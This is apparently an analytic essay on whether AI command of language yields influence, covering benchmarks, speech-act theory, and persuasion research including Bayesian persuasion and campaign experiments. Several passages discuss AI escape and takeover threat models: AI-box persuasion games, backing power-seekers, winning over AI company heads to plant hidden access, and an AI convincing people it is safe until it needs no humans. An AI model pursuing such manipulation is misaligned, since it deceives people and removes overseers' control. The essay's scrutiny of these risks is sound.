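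In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that no amount of text is enough to learn what words mean. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages by an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it excels at finding statistical patterns. After a while it can predict how B will respond to almost anything A writes, so it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

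The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it replies that the catapult is a great idea, as B might have, but it could not build one. Then a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus does not know what bears or sticks are, and it cannot recombine old messages into useful advice. A learns too late that no person was answering.

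Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which lies outside language. A system trained only on words gets no examples of that relation, so they conclude that the system cannot learn meaning. Similarly, they argue that a machine trained on many programs, but never on their inputs and outputs, would be unable to run one.

The bear scene depends on the octopus having read very little. LLMs learn from text that includes advice about bears, descriptions of sticks and a great deal about what frightened people want, and they can give A sensible suggestions. Bender and Koller could reply that this is still only form. But then their conclusion follows largely from their definition of meaning, and a system that lacked meaning in their sense could behave as usefully, or as dangerously, as one that had it. In the Othello experiments, a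 small network also recovered the state of the board from lists of moves alone. The programming example is also much weaker now, because reward training runs a model's code and scores the result.

The part of the story most relevant to the influence claim comes before the bear, when the octopus keeps A's trust without understanding a word. It might have gotten A to move camp or light a fire by sending whatever message usually came before A did such things. Bender and Koller meant to show what a system cannot learn from text, but their story also shows that a system may not need to understand people to influence them.

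### Learning an unfamiliar game

The octopus failed when something new happened. Until recently LLMs seemed to have the same weakness, and in 2024 Rothschild wrote that no AI system learned new video games as quickly as people do. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures something close to this ability. In *ARC-AGI-3*, Henry, Wexler and colleagues (2026) describe the test as a set of abstract, turn-based environments that a player must explore without being told the rules or the goal. The player sees a coloured grid, chooses an action and sees how the grid changes. The designers avoided language and outside knowledge, so a model cannot succeed by recalling what it has read.

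ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. People solved every environment, but not everyone solved every one. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among only the players who completed it. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's result, but its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made luck too important, since one unlucky early choice could spoil an otherwise good game. An AI system's score depends on how many levels it completes and how few actions it needs.

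Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly in 2026. At the launch in March, the best model reached 0.37%, according to Noqta (2026), a technology site. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game.

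ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. OpenAI had argued for these features in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. With the two settings turned on, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels.

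In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) treats the gap as a reason to distrust the higher score. However, the adapter adds memory and gives no hints about the games, and ARC Prize's results suggest that memory was the main obstacle. On the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning its operators allowed. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning turned off. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies. But anyone who used an agent to pursue influence would give it as much memory as they could, so the higher score is more relevant to control.

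With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games. The designers had taken language out of the test, but Astra succeeded partly by turning the games back into text. In its notes, it invented a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and the moves it planned. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to find paths through a maze, then added others for combat and for predicting the movements of guards.

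This is serious evidence against the view that LLMs cannot cope with anything new, but the games test only a narrow kind of novelty. ARC Prize says that their mechanics are deterministic and their goals fixed, and that it does not consider Astra to be AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, calls the result impressive but says the key question is how robust the ability is. He expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. What Astra learns also stays in its notes and the running conversation and doesn't change the network, whereas years in a job change a person.

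### Hands and unwritten knowledge

Even enthusiasts make an exception for physical work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post in his newsletter One Useful Thing, the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. But he defines AGI by the intellectual tasks people do with a computer, which leaves out dealing with the physical world and other people.

A test that the company Artificial Analysis released in November 2026 shows that AI models still perform some physical tasks poorly. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that nine models wrote code to direct a simulated humanoid robot, while separate software kept it balanced. All nine could steer it around packages in a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine, and together they placed five dishes in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher. Grasping was the main difficulty.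 The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, still completed 61 of its 100 attempts across all the tasks.

Progress is fast here too. By Anthropic's own figures, reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for the previous version. Some of the failures may also come from the software between the model and the robot. In a separate experiment with real robotic arms, better controls raised Astra's success rate at standing bottles upright from five in ten attempts to ten in ten, without any change to the model. An AI system without physical skill could also hire people to do physical work.

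Unwritten know-how is harder to test, because writing down the right answer turns it into written knowledge. An article in The Hedgehog Review (2023) argued that language models cannot capture tacit and bodily knowledge, however large they become. Car repair is a partial test. FenderBender's *Partly Tests Interpreter 3 Against Leading AI Models* reports results from Partly, a company that sells a specialised repair model. Given a car's identification number and access to the web, the best general model identified the exact variant for 4 cars in 20, while Partly's model identified 19. When the models suggested work missing from a repair plan, 37% of Partly's suggestions matched what the workshop later added, compared with 17% for the best general model.

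The company Partly ran this test on its own product. Some of the missing knowledge is written down in manufacturers' data that the company pays to use. Judging what a damaged car needs is closer to real know-how, and expert estimators often disagree about it. Partly trained its model in part by having estimators take cars apart and label the pieces. Know-how can therefore become training data when someone pays to record it, but recording it takes time and captures only what experts can put into words or labels.

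## The case that command of language gives power

An AI system without hands or know-how could still change a great deal if people who have both act on what it writes. Defenders of the influence claim give two reasons to expect this. Institutions such as law and money work through words, so a system that writes well could operate them. People also change their minds in conversation, so a system that argues well could persuade them to do what it cannot do itself.

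### Law, money and religion

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has taken the argument about institutions to a wide audience. In March 2023, ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4, he published an article in the New York Times with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, the founders of the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology. They warned that AI's mastery of language lets it "hack and manipulate the operating system of civilization" (Mollman, 2023, *A.I. is ‘seizing the master key of civilization’*). They asked what life would be like if a non-human intelligence shaped a large share of the stories, laws and policies that people encounter.

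Harari developed the idea a month later in *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*. He pointed out that people created human rights by telling stories and writing laws, and that these rights are not in our DNA. Similarly, more than 90% of money is only digital information, and it has value because people believe what bankers and finance ministers tell them about it. His examples of capable storytellers were Sam Bankman-Fried, Elizabeth Holmes and Bernie Madoff, who were not especially good at creating anything of real value. Courts convicted all three of fraud, so they could raise money with their stories, but the stories did not protect them once people wanted it back.

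In the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), a talk recorded at Davos that January, he went further and said that "anything made of words will be taken over by AI", giving law, books and religion as examples. Judaism, he said, gives ultimate authority to the words in its books, and people gain authority by learning those words. Nobody can read and remember all the Jewish books, but an AI system easily could, which would make it the greatest expert on them. He argued that force also depends on words, because anyone who wants an army must first convince thousands of strangers to cooperate, which takes an ideology or a religion.

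The gap in this argument is that an institution may be made of words without being controlled by whoever writes best. A law student may draft a better judgment than the judge does, but only the judge's version can send someone to prison. To find out what an AI system would gain by mastering language, we need to know why only some people's words have this effect.

### Sentences that change facts

Some sentences perform an act when someone says them. The British philosopher J. L. Austin called these performative utterances in *How to Do Things with Words*, a set of lectures published in 1962. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You are now Treasurer of the Corporation", which makes someone treasurer if the speaker has the authority to appoint one. Most changes, such as losing ten pounds, can't be made just by announcing them.

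A performative can work or fail, but it isn't true or false as a description is. EBSCO's *How to Do Things with Words by John Langshaw Austin* gives Austin's first condition for success: a conventional procedure must exist in which certain people say certain words in certain circumstances. If a passer-by stands in front of an ocean liner and says "I declare this ship the Noam Chomsky", the ship's name doesn't change, a kind of failure Austin called a misfire. An insincere performative, by contrast, still takes effect. Someone who promises to come to lunch without intending to come has still made a promise. An AI system's words could therefore take effect without any sincere intention behind them, but they would misfire if the system lacked the necessary authority.

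John Searle, an American philosopher whom Austin taught, built a theory of society on this idea. His *Human Social Reality and Language* begins with the formula "X counts as Y in context C". Certain noises count as an English sentence, certain sentences count as a promise, certain promises count as a legal contract, and a certain kind of contract counts as getting married. People can add any number of levels. At each level something gains what Searle calls a status function, a job it can do only because people accept that it has a particular status. For example, a 20-euro note buys lunch only because people accept it as money, whereas a knife cuts because of its shape.

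Searle calls the sentences that create statuses declarations. They are unusual because they combine the features of an order and a statement. If a man shops from his wife's list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys, the two lists end up identical. But the shopping is supposed to match the wife's list, whereas the detective's list is supposed to match the shopping. An order is like the wife's list, and a statement is like the detective's. When the chair of a meeting says "the meeting is adjourned", saying so adjourns the meeting, which also makes the sentence an accurate description of it.

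Searle thinks people create statuses in order to create power. A status brings rights, duties and permissions, which give people reasons to act regardless of what they want. A lecturer who has promised to give a talk has a reason to get out of bed even if he would rather stay there. Words can therefore get people to act without persuading them. A clerk may pay an invoice she thinks is a waste of money, because it is valid and paying it is her job.

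He also explains that an institution needs little physical substance. Most money is just a bank's record of what each customer has, and spending it only means changing the records. But being able to edit the records isn't enough to give a system the power of money, because an entry made without authority is an error or a theft, and the bank will reverse it if it finds out.

*Restructuring Searle's Making the Social World* objects that Searle overestimates the role of language in institutions. Searle himself says that nearly all political systems need soldiers and police to support their institutions, and that dictators are usually insecure because a status lasts only while people accept it. If institutions depend mainly on acceptance, and people accept a government partly out of habit or fear, then fluent writing gives less power than Harari suggests.

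### How one sentence ends a contract

Suppose a bakery buys flour from a mill under a one-year contract, and the mill receives an email from the bakery that reads "This contract is terminated." The details vary between countries and contracts, but for the email to end the contract, something like the following must be true:

1. The contract exists and is still in force. If it expired last week, there is nothing to end.
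2. The contract or the law gives the bakery a way out. A clause might let either side leave with 30 days' notice, or the mill might have delivered contaminated flour.
3. The sender has authority to act for the bakery. The owner does. An apprentice does not, even if he types the same words on the same computer.
4. The sender means the email as notice. The sentence has no effect in a draft, a joke or a novel. If a lawyer writes it to a colleague while summarising the file, it is only a report, and it may be false.
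5. The notice takes the required form and reaches the right person. If the contract demands a signed letter, an email may not count.
6. Other people treat the contract as over. The mill does not have to agree, but it can dispute the notice, and then a judge decides whether it worked. If it did not, the bakery may itself have broken the contract by refusing the next delivery.

None of this takes eloquence, since a child or a language model from years ago could write the sentence. Its power comes from the sender's position and the procedure. Harari is right that institutions operate through words, but it does not follow that skill with words gives someone power over institutions.

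Skill matters more in reading and drafting contracts than in wording the sentence itself. An AI system that read the contract closely might find a way out that the owner had missed. It might also draft the next contract so that the bakery, but not the mill, could leave whenever it liked. A plain sentence from the bakery would then have more effect than before.

### Borrowed authority

The main objection to the argument from institutions is that AI systems generally have no standing of their own, meaning the recognised authority that makes a person's words count as a law, an order, a contract or a payment. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that a speaker may lack the authority to bring about a change by speaking.

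Some philosophers doubt that a chatbot can perform speech acts at all. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) ask whether chatbots can make assertions, one of the most ordinary speech acts, and find weighty considerations on both sides. One argument against is that assertion has rules, and a speaker must be open to sanctions for breaking them, but nobody can sanction a chatbot in the relevant way. By the same reasoning, a chatbot could not be a party to a contract, because a party has to bear the consequences of breaking it.

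The usual reply is that people lend AI systems their own authority. A minister who signs a regulation drafted by an AI system gives legal force to every word, including the parts she has not read. An employee who forwards an AI summary of a dispute to the board vouches for the system's choice of facts. A firm that gives an agent access to its email and bank account approves in advance messages and payments that none of its staff will see before they go out. Officials already rely on machine-written text in some of these ways.

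In the bakery, the owner might tell an agent to "deal with the suppliers" and mean only to have it chase late deliveries. Many legal systems hold a firm to what someone says on its behalf if the firm let that person appear authorised. If courts applied that rule to software, an email from the agent could end the flour contract even though the owner never meant to give it that power.

How much influence this gives the system depends on how carefully people check its work. A minister who reads each draft and often sends it back keeps most of the power, as a president does with a good speechwriter. A manager who approves two hundred documents a day can refuse any of them but rarely has time to find a reason to, so the system decides most of what the approved documents say.

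Letting a chatbot speak for a person also makes it unclear who is responsible for what it says. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that treating chatbots as people's proxies does not settle this question, and concludes that either chatbots do not really speak or we need a broader idea of responsibility. The uncertainty is a serious problem for anyone seeking redress, but it does little to limit the chatbot's influence, because a payment can go through even if nobody can agree on who made it.

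Standing can arise even when nobody signs anything. Searle imagines a group that keeps saying it had better not decide anything until Sally arrives. Sally has become the boss without a rule or an appointment. A team that won't decide until it has consulted its AI system has given the system a similar position.

The standing that people lend an AI system gives it influence rather than control, as long as they can take it back. Harari worries that they may wait too long to do so. At Davos he told the partly mythical story of a British king who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and Scots. The mercenaries won, noticed that the country was rich and its people weak and divided, and took it for themselves. The mercenaries had swords, however, whereas an AI agent whose only power is a borrowed email account loses that power when the owner changes the password. Harari also asked whether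 countries would recognise AI systems as legal persons, which would give them standing of their own. Corporations already have that status, but people make the corporations' decisions and can dissolve them.

### Changing minds

Austin distinguished between what a speaker does in saying something and the effect it has on the listener. Saying "I urge you to shut the door" is enough to urge someone, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, but nobody can persuade a person by saying "I persuade you". The bakery's notice can take effect even if the mill objects, whereas persuasion happens only if the listener is convinced, which no official position can guarantee. Skill with language therefore matters much more for persuasion, and it may help a system obtain the standing it lacks.

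Bostrom thought an AI system might escape human control with the help of social manipulation, which combines an understanding of psychology with skill in rhetoric. From 2002 onwards, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to show that the people guarding a confined AI would be a weak point. He played the AI in text-only conversations with volunteers who were sure they would never let it out. By his own account, they let it out in three of five games.

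These role-plays are weak evidence. Yudkowsky did not publish the transcripts, so nobody else can tell whether his argument would work on a real guard or worked only because it was a game. For example, a volunteer might agree to lose because a surprising result would make people take the danger more seriously. The games also had few players, all of whom chose to take part. At most, the games suggest that a clever person can sometimes talk another person out of a firm commitment by text.

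Kokotajlo was interested in much smaller advantages than Bostrom's "superpower", and mostly in tools that people would use on each other. One kind would work out which messages succeed with which audiences. Another would choose what people see, so that someone researching a question would tend to reach the conclusion the search results favoured. A third would follow a conversation and coach one of the speakers. He thought a chatbot that wasn't smart enough to be a good companion might still be a good coach. Coaching also gets around people's distrust of machines, since the words come from a person they know.

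Small improvements to a message could matter because they compound as it spreads from person to person. Kokotajlo's example is a tool that makes messages 10% better at spreading. Suppose each reader of an ordinary message passes it on to one new reader, and each reader of the improved message passes it on to 1.1 on average. In the 20th round of sharing, the improved message reaches about 6.7 times as many new readers (1.1²⁰). This assumes that the advantage lasts and that there are always more people to reach. In practice, the advantage usually fades and new readers run out.

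He also expected such tools to improve quickly once they existed, because software can learn from millions of conversations, while earlier propagandists had only slow and unreliable signs of success. He mainly feared that political and religious movements would use the tools on their own members, making those members more committed and harder to reason with.

Even so, Kokotajlo did not expect a large overall shift, since defences would improve too. He gave only a 5% chance that the problem would prove more important than AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. One reply to his post added that if everyone has persuasion tools, the ideas people already find attractive will benefit most. Someone who wanted humanity to devote itself to making paperclips would still be at a big disadvantage. This is reassuring about AI systems with very strange goals, but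 less so about systems whose goals sound appealing.

*Artificial Influence* presents a more worrying picture and explains why an AI system might persuade better than a person. The system can write many replies and send the one most likely to work, like a politician with a team of speechwriters. It does not get tired or lose patience. A doctor may see a patient every few months, but an AI system could encourage the same patient every day to exercise, and adjust its approach based on what had worked on others. It can also take on the role of an expert and gain more trust than it deserves.

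The paper lists disadvantages too. An AI system has no body language, and it has not tasted the food at a restaurant it reviews. People may distrust it because it is new, or because they distrust the company that owns it. In 2023, nobody knew whether people would conform to a machine's opinions in private, as they often do to the opinions of people around them. Most of the advantages come from quantity, such as more drafts and more conversations, and most of the disadvantages concern trust. Experiments have since measured how some of these advantages and disadvantages balance out.

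Trust may grow if people form relationships with chatbots. Harari calls intimacy the most efficient weapon in a political battle for minds. His example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and lost his job after saying so publicly. Harari thinks the claim was probably false, but is struck that a chatbot could lead someone to risk a lucrative career for it. *Artificial Influence* adds that Google never intended LaMDA to convince anyone of this. Lemoine's case shows that such influence is possible, but not how common it is among chatbot users.

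*Artificial Influence* warns that if AI systems became more persuasive than 99% of people, human beliefs might come to follow those of the systems or of the small group that runs them. But even very influential people can struggle to get the result they want. The paper also describes how Upton Sinclair wrote his novel *The Jungle* to win support for socialism and instead got the public to demand safer food.

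A persuasive AI might not need to hide its aims. *Partial value takeover without world takeover* argues that an AI with unusual values might do better by promoting them openly, in essays, videos and everyday conversations, than by staying quiet and betting on a slim chance of total power. If it persuaded 1% of the world, it might expect to get about 1% of the future. Such a campaign would be easy to see, and critics could answer it, but it could succeed long before any AI was capable of taking over. People whose values had changed might also see no reason to change them back.

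### A few decision-makers

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI system could find people who want power and help them get it, without having to win over the public. It could back several at once, abandon the failures and put more effort into those who made progress. If each had an independent 1% chance of success, backing 100 of them would give a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. The chances would not really be independent, though, because all 100 would face similar courts, police forces and rivals, and the discovery of one plot would put people on guard against the others.

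The theory of institutions helps to explain why persuading a few people might be enough to have a very large effect. A general's order moves thousands of soldiers, most of whom need no persuading, because in Searle's theory the order gives them a reason to act that does not depend on what they want. An AI system that persuaded the general would get the soldiers' obedience too, as long as they accepted the order as legitimate. The essay points out that twentieth-century dictators had enough power to order the building of weapons and military infrastructure.

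Close decisions can also magnify a small advantage in persuasion. Suppose that five directors are voting on a plan, each with a 50% chance of approving it, and that a skilled advocate raises each director's chance to 60%. If they decide independently, the chance of a majority rises from 50% to 68%. If the board were firmly opposed, raising each director's chance from 5% to 15% would leave only about a 3% chance of a majority. A small advantage is therefore most useful to a system that can choose when to make its case, or wait for a crisis in which people are unsure what to do.

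The most obvious targets in the essay are the heads of AI companies. The essay argues that they already expect AI to turn out well, and that people tend to favour what they helped to create. Winning one over would give an AI influence over a company whose models write code that runs almost everywhere and talk to nearly a billion people. However, this argument depends heavily on guesses about particular executives' characters. An executive's engineers and board could also refuse to go along, especially with a plan to put hidden access into other people's software.

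Some commenters on the essay suggest a less dramatic route. A likeable AI system, not necessarily a very clever one, might attract several talented people who became attached to it and trusted each other because of it. The system would bring them together, and they would do the planning themselves. Other commenters are more sceptical. One argues that evolution has long been improving human persuasion because it helps people reproduce, so it may be harder for machines to surpass us at persuasion than at mathematics. Another expects that if AI made everyone more persuasive, more people would compete for power and it would end up more evenly spread.

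One commenter asks what an AI system would do with its new power if it still needed people to run civilisation. Another answers that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, then speed up the introduction of robots until it no longer needed human help. That plan requires much more than a modest edge over a few decision-makers, because the system would have to keep engineers, regulators and rival companies convinced for years while any of them could look for evidence that it was lying.

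## The case that people are hard to move with words

Listeners know that speakers have motives, and they discount what they hear accordingly. Sceptics of AI influence through text cite economic theory, in which words have little effect on a listener who thinks clearly about the speaker's aims, and field experiments in which professional campaigners talked to voters and changed almost nobody's vote.

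### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, doesn't bind the sender and can't be checked. Much of what a chatbot says fits this description, although a program the user can run does not. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) asked how much a receiver can learn from such messages. In their model, a sender who knows some fact sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The receiver knows what the sender wants and takes this into account when interpreting the message.

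Suppose a garden designer knows the right amount for a client to spend but would always like her to spend £100 more. The client knows about this bias, but all she knows about the right amount is that it is between £0 and £1,000, with every amount equally likely. For each of them, the loss is the square of the gap between what she spends and what they want her to spend, so large gaps matter much more than small ones.

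If the client believed exact figures, the designer would add £100 to all of them. The client would learn to subtract £100, the designer would then add £200, and the figures would soon mean nothing. But a vague message can still be informative. The designer says "small job" if the right amount is below £300 and "big job" if it is above. The client spends the middle of the range, £150 or £650. When the right amount is exactly £300, the designer would like her to spend £400, halfway between the two, so either message suits him equally. Below £300 he prefers £150, and above it he prefers £650, so he has no reason to lie.

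The designer can convey more detail when his interests conflict less with the client's. If he wanted only £10 extra, he could credibly distinguish seven ranges. If he wanted £250 extra or more, the client would learn nothing from him. Crawford and Sobel prove a general version of this, in which the sender reveals only the range that contains the truth, and show that messages carry more information when the two sides' preferences are more alike. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* lecture slides, the sender can reveal everything if the two sides' interests are identical, but if their interests are directly opposed, the receiver does no better than if the sender babbled.

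If an AI system wanted control over people and its users knew this, it would be close to the second extreme, and its reassurances would be worthless. This argument depends on users knowing what the system wants. A client who wrongly believed the designer was unbiased would follow the designer's exact figures and overspend by £100 every time.

### The prosecutor and the judge

A sender has more influence when the listener can trust the evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to get the verdict right, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but he must by law report the full result, and the judge knows exactly how he designed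 the investigation.

With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect test, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with a test that flags every guilty defendant and also flags 3 in 7 of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it flags all 30 guilty people and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

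P(guilty | flagged) = 0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

P(guilty | not flagged) = 0

She convicts everyone the test flags, which is 60% of defendants, even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions. Her average belief has not moved:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3

A speaker cannot push a rational listener's average belief in a chosen direction by choosing the evidence. If a judge could predict that an investigation would leave her more convinced of guilt on average, she would already be more convinced. Evidence that raises her belief in guilt in some cases has to lower it in others.

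The prosecutor can still change her decisions. When her belief falls from 0.3 to 0, he loses nothing, because she was going to acquit anyway. When it rises to 0.5, she convicts. He gains by moving her belief just far enough to change the verdict. He cannot get more than 60% of defendants convicted, because if the test flagged even one more innocent person, fewer than half of the flagged defendants would be guilty and she would acquit them all.

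For a yes-or-no decision like this one, the ceiling is the starting belief divided by the belief needed to act, here 0.3 / 0.5. The ceiling is much lower when the listener starts out doubtful and demands near certainty. Suppose a rational guard thinks there is a 1% chance that releasing a confined AI system is safe, and will release it only if he becomes 90% sure. He would release it at most 1.1% of the time, however long they talked. Lying would not help the system either, because Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other communication game lets a sender gain more than theirs does.

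The judge is no worse off for listening. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about 70 defendants in 100. With the prosecutor's test, she is right about the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits, which is also 70. The people harmed are the 30 innocent defendants she convicts. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that if persuasion systematically harms the people it is aimed at, those people may not be fully rational.

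The prosecutor's trick also works only when the decision has a threshold. In another example, a lobbying group pays for a study to influence a politician, who can set a policy anywhere on a scale. The group does best with either a fully informative study or none, depending on how closely its aims match the politician's. Yet studies funded by an industry often seem to favour it. Kamenica and Gentzkow offer three explanations: the audience is not fully rational, the lobbyists can distort the results afterwards, or real incentives differ from those in the example.

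### How users differ from the judge

According to Kamenica's (2019) review, the research that followed concentrates on people who understand how the information was generated and react to it rationally. In the model, both sides also start with the same beliefs, and the sender reports results honestly. A conversation with a chatbot may meet none of these conditions, but not every unmet condition helps the persuader.

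The sceptics' case is stronger when a source's honesty is not guaranteed, because a source that people suspect of lying too often can lose its influence all at once. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers a central bank that sometimes publishes an honest report and sometimes publishes whatever the country's leader wants, while firms cannot tell which kind they are reading. Similarly, suppose the prosecutor in the courtroom example sometimes controls the laboratory and has it flag everyone. As long as this happens in no more than 3 in 7 cases, he can compensate by making the honest test stricter and still get his 60% conviction rate. Beyond that point, fewer than half of the flagged defendants would be guilty whatever he did, so the judge would ignore every report and the conviction rate would drop to zero.

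Different starting beliefs can help the persuader. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, analyses a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work harder on a policy. In its example, no experiment helps the politician if the two start with the same beliefs, and the paper then examines what changes when their beliefs differ. The rule that evidence leaves a listener's average belief unchanged holds only under the listener's own starting beliefs. If the judge thought that 30% of defendants were guilty but the true figure was 60%, a perfect test would raise her average belief from 0.3 to 0.6. A well-informed AI system could therefore move people predictably towards the truth, but it could choose to correct only the mistakes that stood in its way.

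The assumption that fails most clearly is that listeners know how the speaker selected the evidence. A chatbot might know twenty relevant facts and mention only the five that favour one side, and its user cannot see the other fifteen. A naive judge takes every flag as proof of guilt, so the prosecutor can flag everyone. The judge then convicts all 100 defendants and is right about 30 of them, whereas without any evidence she would have acquitted everyone and been right about 70. The theory's limit on persuasion does not apply to her. The theory is reassuring only to the extent that people are more like the first judge than this one.

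### Open vigilance

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are hard to persuade. He begins by reasoning that if our ancestors had believed everything they heard, speakers would have exploited them until listening did more harm than good, and people would have stopped listening. Since people depend heavily on communication, he concludes that they must have evolved ways to filter what they hear, which he calls open vigilance.

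On this account, people compare a claim with what they already believe and resist it if the two conflict. They weigh any argument offered for it, and they consider whether the speaker is likely to know the truth and whether the speaker's interests match their own. That last check is an everyday version of the cheap-talk result.

Vigilance is "open" because a good argument or a reliable source can still change someone's mind. Mercier thinks that people err towards distrust, rejecting useful truths more often than they believe harmful lies. When mass persuasion seems to work, he argues, it has usually told people what they were already inclined to believe. His examples include Nazi radio propaganda, which increased hostility to Jews in places with a long history of it but seems to have backfired where that history was weak.

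He also distinguishes beliefs people act on from beliefs they merely profess. In 2016 a rumour spread that a pizza restaurant in Washington was hiding a child-abuse ring, and many Americans told pollsters they believed it. One man went there with a rifle to free the children. Nearly all the others made no such attempt, which would be odd if they really thought children were being held there.

Mercier's account is reassuring about strangers who make surprising claims, but less so about chatbots, because people's filters developed for dealing with other people. People know to be wary of a salesman who earns a commission, but a chatbot has no obvious stake in what its user decides, and the user can't see any bias that its training gave it. A chatbot also knows a great deal and is usually right, so by the standards of open vigilance it has earned some trust.

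### Forty-nine campaign experiments

American election campaigns are a good test of persuasion in practice because they spend heavily on it and researchers can measure the votes. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) collected 40 field studies, most of them randomised experiments. In a typical one, a real campaign chose a list of voters, and researchers randomly picked some of them to receive letters, phone calls, advertisements or visits. The researchers then used surveys or local election results to find out whether those voters had supported the campaign's candidate more often than the rest.

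A meta-analysis combines many studies into one average, giving more weight to the precise ones. Kalla and Broockman found an average effect of almost zero for contact in the last two months of a general election, but not in every other setting:

| Type of contact | Average effect (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier, measured immediately | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
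| General election, earlier, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary elections | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

An effect of 0.13 percentage points means a campaign wins over about one voter for every 800 it contacts. On the most optimistic reading of the evidence, it wins over one in 175.

Earlier studies of face-to-face conversation were too imprecise to show whether it works better than a letter. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran nine studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers door to door. The canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them and then explained the candidates' records on it. These studies provided about ten times as much statistical evidence on personal contact as all the earlier ones combined, and their average effect was also zero.

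Random assignment of voters rules out an old objection to such findings, that campaigns do persuade people but rival campaigns cancel each other out. To cancel the effect in these experiments, an opposing campaign would have had to know which voters had been contacted and respond only to them.

Kalla and Broockman explain the pattern by how much voters already have to guide their choice. In a general election the candidates have party labels, most people agree with their own party, and by the final weeks they have heard all the arguments they are likely to remember. Primaries and ballot measures have no party label to follow. Contact months before a general election sometimes moves people, because the other side's case is not yet familiar, but the effect fades before they vote. The fading appears both in the averages and within four studies in which the timing of contact and measurement varied.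 The result for ballot measures is much firmer than the one for primaries, where the interval is wide enough to include zero.

Kalla and Broockman also found a rare exception in general elections. Campaigns could change votes when the opposing candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked unusually hard to find persuadable voters. Working America found these voters by running experiments early in the season to learn which kinds of people responded, since polling and intuition were poor guides. *What Campaigns Need to Know About the Difficulty of Persuading*, their briefing on the research, reports that this targeting produced an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race.

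The study is strong evidence that brief contact rarely changes a vote for a candidate with a party label, which is among the most settled choices people make. An AI system seeking influence could target choices that are easier to change. A shift of three percentage points would decide a close referendum, and few decisions at work involve anything like a party label. The one method that worked in general elections relied on repeated experiments to find receptive people. Those experiments took a large organisation months, but a chatbot provider with millions of daily conversations could run them continuously.

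### Acting against one's own interest

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that people already perform some tasks nearly as well as possible, because the remaining errors come from chance and no amount of intelligence can remove them. Their examples include persuasion and forecasting political events. They predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

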